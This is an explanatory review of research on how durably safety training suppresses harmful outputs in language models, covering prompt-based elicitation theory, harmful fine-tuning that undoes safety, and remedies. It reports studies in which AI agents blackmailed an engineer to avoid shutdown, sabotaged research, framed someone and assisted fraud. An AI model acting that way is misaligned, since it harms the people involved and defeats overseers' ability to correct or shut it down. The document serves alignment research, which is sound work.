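The model's win rate against a fixed rival on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training is plain SFT, so likelihood training can also produce deep suppression. PEARL applies the same idea with a reward, starting its RL samples partway through bad answers.

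A staged form of DPO in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also suppressed the later tokens of unsafe replies more strongly than standard DPO did. Between tokens 20 and 100, its suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's per-token measure, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

A model may also detect that a reply is harmful but continue it anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's hidden states distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. The signal is weak at the reply's own tokens but becomes strong when software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

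### Can a prompt always bring the behaviour back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making a behaviour rare can never make a model safe from a determined user. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. A prompt is evidence about which part is writing, so the weights update by Bayes' rule. If each sentence of the prompt is typically e^β times as likely under the bad part, n sentences multiply the odds of the bad part by about e^(βn). So if α is above zero, a long enough prompt of this kind can make the bad part dominate.

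The theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the bad part scores at most γ on average, where γ is below zero. It proves that some prompt of

n = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Suppose β is 3 and ε is 0.01. If the bad part has a weight of one in a million, a prompt of about 6.6 sentences is enough. Cutting the weight to one in a billion raises this to only 8.9. Having a perfect judge choose the best of 100 replies would add just 1.5 sentences.

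The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model's parameters stay fixed, and nothing limits the length of the prompt.
- The bad part has a weight above zero.
- The two parts remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the bad part keeps favouring it by at least β on average.
- The bad part stays bad after every possible prompt.

The last assumption, that the model contains a part that is bad whatever comes before, is the most doubtful. RL with a KL penalty leaves every text some probability, but that doesn't imply such a part exists. A bot might occasionally start an insult but then usually apologise, and recovery training pushes a model towards apologising in such cases. So the theorem shows that a low rate of unwanted text doesn't guarantee safety, but not that users can bring back every suppressed output.

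Nobody knows how to split a real model into two such parts, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B's chat model to behave badly and used it in place of the bad part. The original chat model began to behave badly after prompts of around three sentences, about the length that their fitted values of α and β predicted.

Their estimate of β was also about five times as large for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that RL from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would make it easier to bring out. For example, training might cut α 10,000-fold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, but raise β from 1 to 5. The prompt needed to give the two parts equal weight would then shrink from 4.6 sentences to 2.8.

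### What later training undoes

Suppression that depends on a few opening tokens is also easy to train away. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Training on harmless data also raised the rate, to 23.4% with summaries of conversations and 15.4% with database queries. Gemma's chat model stayed below 3% in the same tests, so the risk varies between models.

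The researchers then tried protecting the opening. Their loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by a weight,

w = 2σ(βₜ × log(π_original / π_θ))

where π_original and π_θ are the token's probabilities before fine-tuning and now. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was. The constant βₜ sets how fast it shrinks at position t. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training makes a token ten times as probable, its weight falls to 0.02 in the second position but only to 0.89 in the tenth. The opening therefore stays nearly fixed while the rest of the reply can change.

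With this loss, the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate to only 4.6%, and the conversation summaries raised it to 3.2%. Llama's summaries were almost as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy after training on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A developer that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose such a loss, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

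How developers first install a behaviour also affects how long it lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy. This training had reduced how often the model chose murder or data theft in fictional agent scenarios. One version had only SFT on example responses, while the other had "midtraining" on synthetic documents about the philosophy before SFT.

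De la Fuente and Conmy trained the SFT-only and midtrained versions further on harmless questions and the model's own answers to them. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its improvement and the midtrained version 39%. They ran the experiment only once for each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

Mixing in the model's own text also helped. SFT on responses written by Claude had lowered Qwen's score on graduate-level science questions. Adding Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions restored most of the score, whether they were included from the start or only afterwards, but the good behaviour eroded when they were added afterwards. Another model's answers to the same questions didn't restore the score. These experiments used only SFT, and de la Fuente and Conmy leave open whether later RL would also erase the behaviour.

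*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks with tools and found that gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. Earlier work on chat had consistently found safety training easy to undo. The paper suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap more in agent tasks than in chat. In chat, safety mostly means refusing, which conflicts with helpfulness. If that explanation is right, politeness should survive later training on good customer service better than refusals do.

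### From chat to agent tasks

Suppression can also fail in situations that its training never covered. In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional workplaces, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training, nearly all of which was RL from human feedback on chats without tools. That kind of training had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat.

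Misbehaviour fell during further RL even in the baseline model, which is evidence against the idea that other training had accidentally rewarded it. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the suppression seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character. In the same way, a support bot could become less polite when a customer asks it to play someone else.

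The researchers then tried several kinds of SFT on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of such responses | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

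The advice data were ordinary chats in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Training on these chats worked as well as training on the larger set, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test mostly improved behaviour only in those scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

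When Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from their RL training to select example responses, the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think this model, like Claude, was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. A reward model trained on chats can therefore fail in agent tasks too, and more RL against it wouldn't fix the problem.

The researchers broadened RL by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their chat prompts, though the tools were never useful for the task. Including these prompts made misbehaviour fall faster during RL, a "small but significant" improvement. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, had a larger effect and cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit of such documents survived later RL, but that RL was itself meant to make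 the model harmless, so this was a weak test of whether the benefit lasts.

Kutasov and colleagues did most of this work with SFT because it was quicker, but they report similar effects from using the same prompts in RL. This suggests that the choice of situations matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

Explaining the reasons for a behaviour may also help it carry over to new situations. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this by training a small model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. Trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of questions. When each example began with a sentence stating the rule, it boxed 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place also raised the rate, to 62.5%, which they can't explain, so the stated rule may account for only part of the effect. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that SFT built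 around a safe role for the model generalised better to unfamiliar safety tests than standard SFT.

Agents continue to misbehave in new ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers.

### Does RL generalise better and forget less?

The best-known evidence that RL carries over better is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows its success under the new rules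 in the text versions of both tasks.

| | Card game | Navigation (correct steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the compared training | 11.5% | 80.8% |
| After more SFT | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| After RL | 15.0% | 91.8% |

RL's gain in the card game is small, and much of the contrast comes from the damage done by SFT. The navigation score after SFT is so low that the model had probably learned to answer with compass directions regardless of the instructions. This failure may come more from narrow training examples than from the likelihood loss, as later studies of SFT's generalisation have argued. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers an explanation based on the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. Chu and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could check, so their result also does not account for the errors of a learned reward model.

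The evidence on forgetting also suggests that the source of the training data matters. *RL's Razor* compared four methods on science questions to find out why RL preserves a model's other abilities. GRPO preserved them well, and so did a version that learned only from the model's correct samples. SFT on outside answers preserved them less well, and adding wrong answers from another model didn't help. So the benefit came from training on the model's own samples, not from penalising bad ones.

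Likelihood training can also provide this benefit. In a small image-recognition task, the researchers worked out which correct labels would move the model least from its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions and with a yes-or-no reward, a policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the original, in KL divergence, among those that always earn the reward. For the support bot, that policy drops the insults and keeps the other replies in their original proportions. This is good for the bot's other skills, but a policy this close to the original may also keep most of what it needs to produce insults, as GPT-2 did after DPO. *RL's Razor* didn't test for this.

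The same closeness could help when RL is the later training. If the company teaches its polite bot a new returns policy with RL, the bot should stay closer to its current behaviour, including its low insult rate, than after SFT on answers that someone else wrote. The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* measured the loss of general knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it is still a prediction that suppression would survive in the same way.
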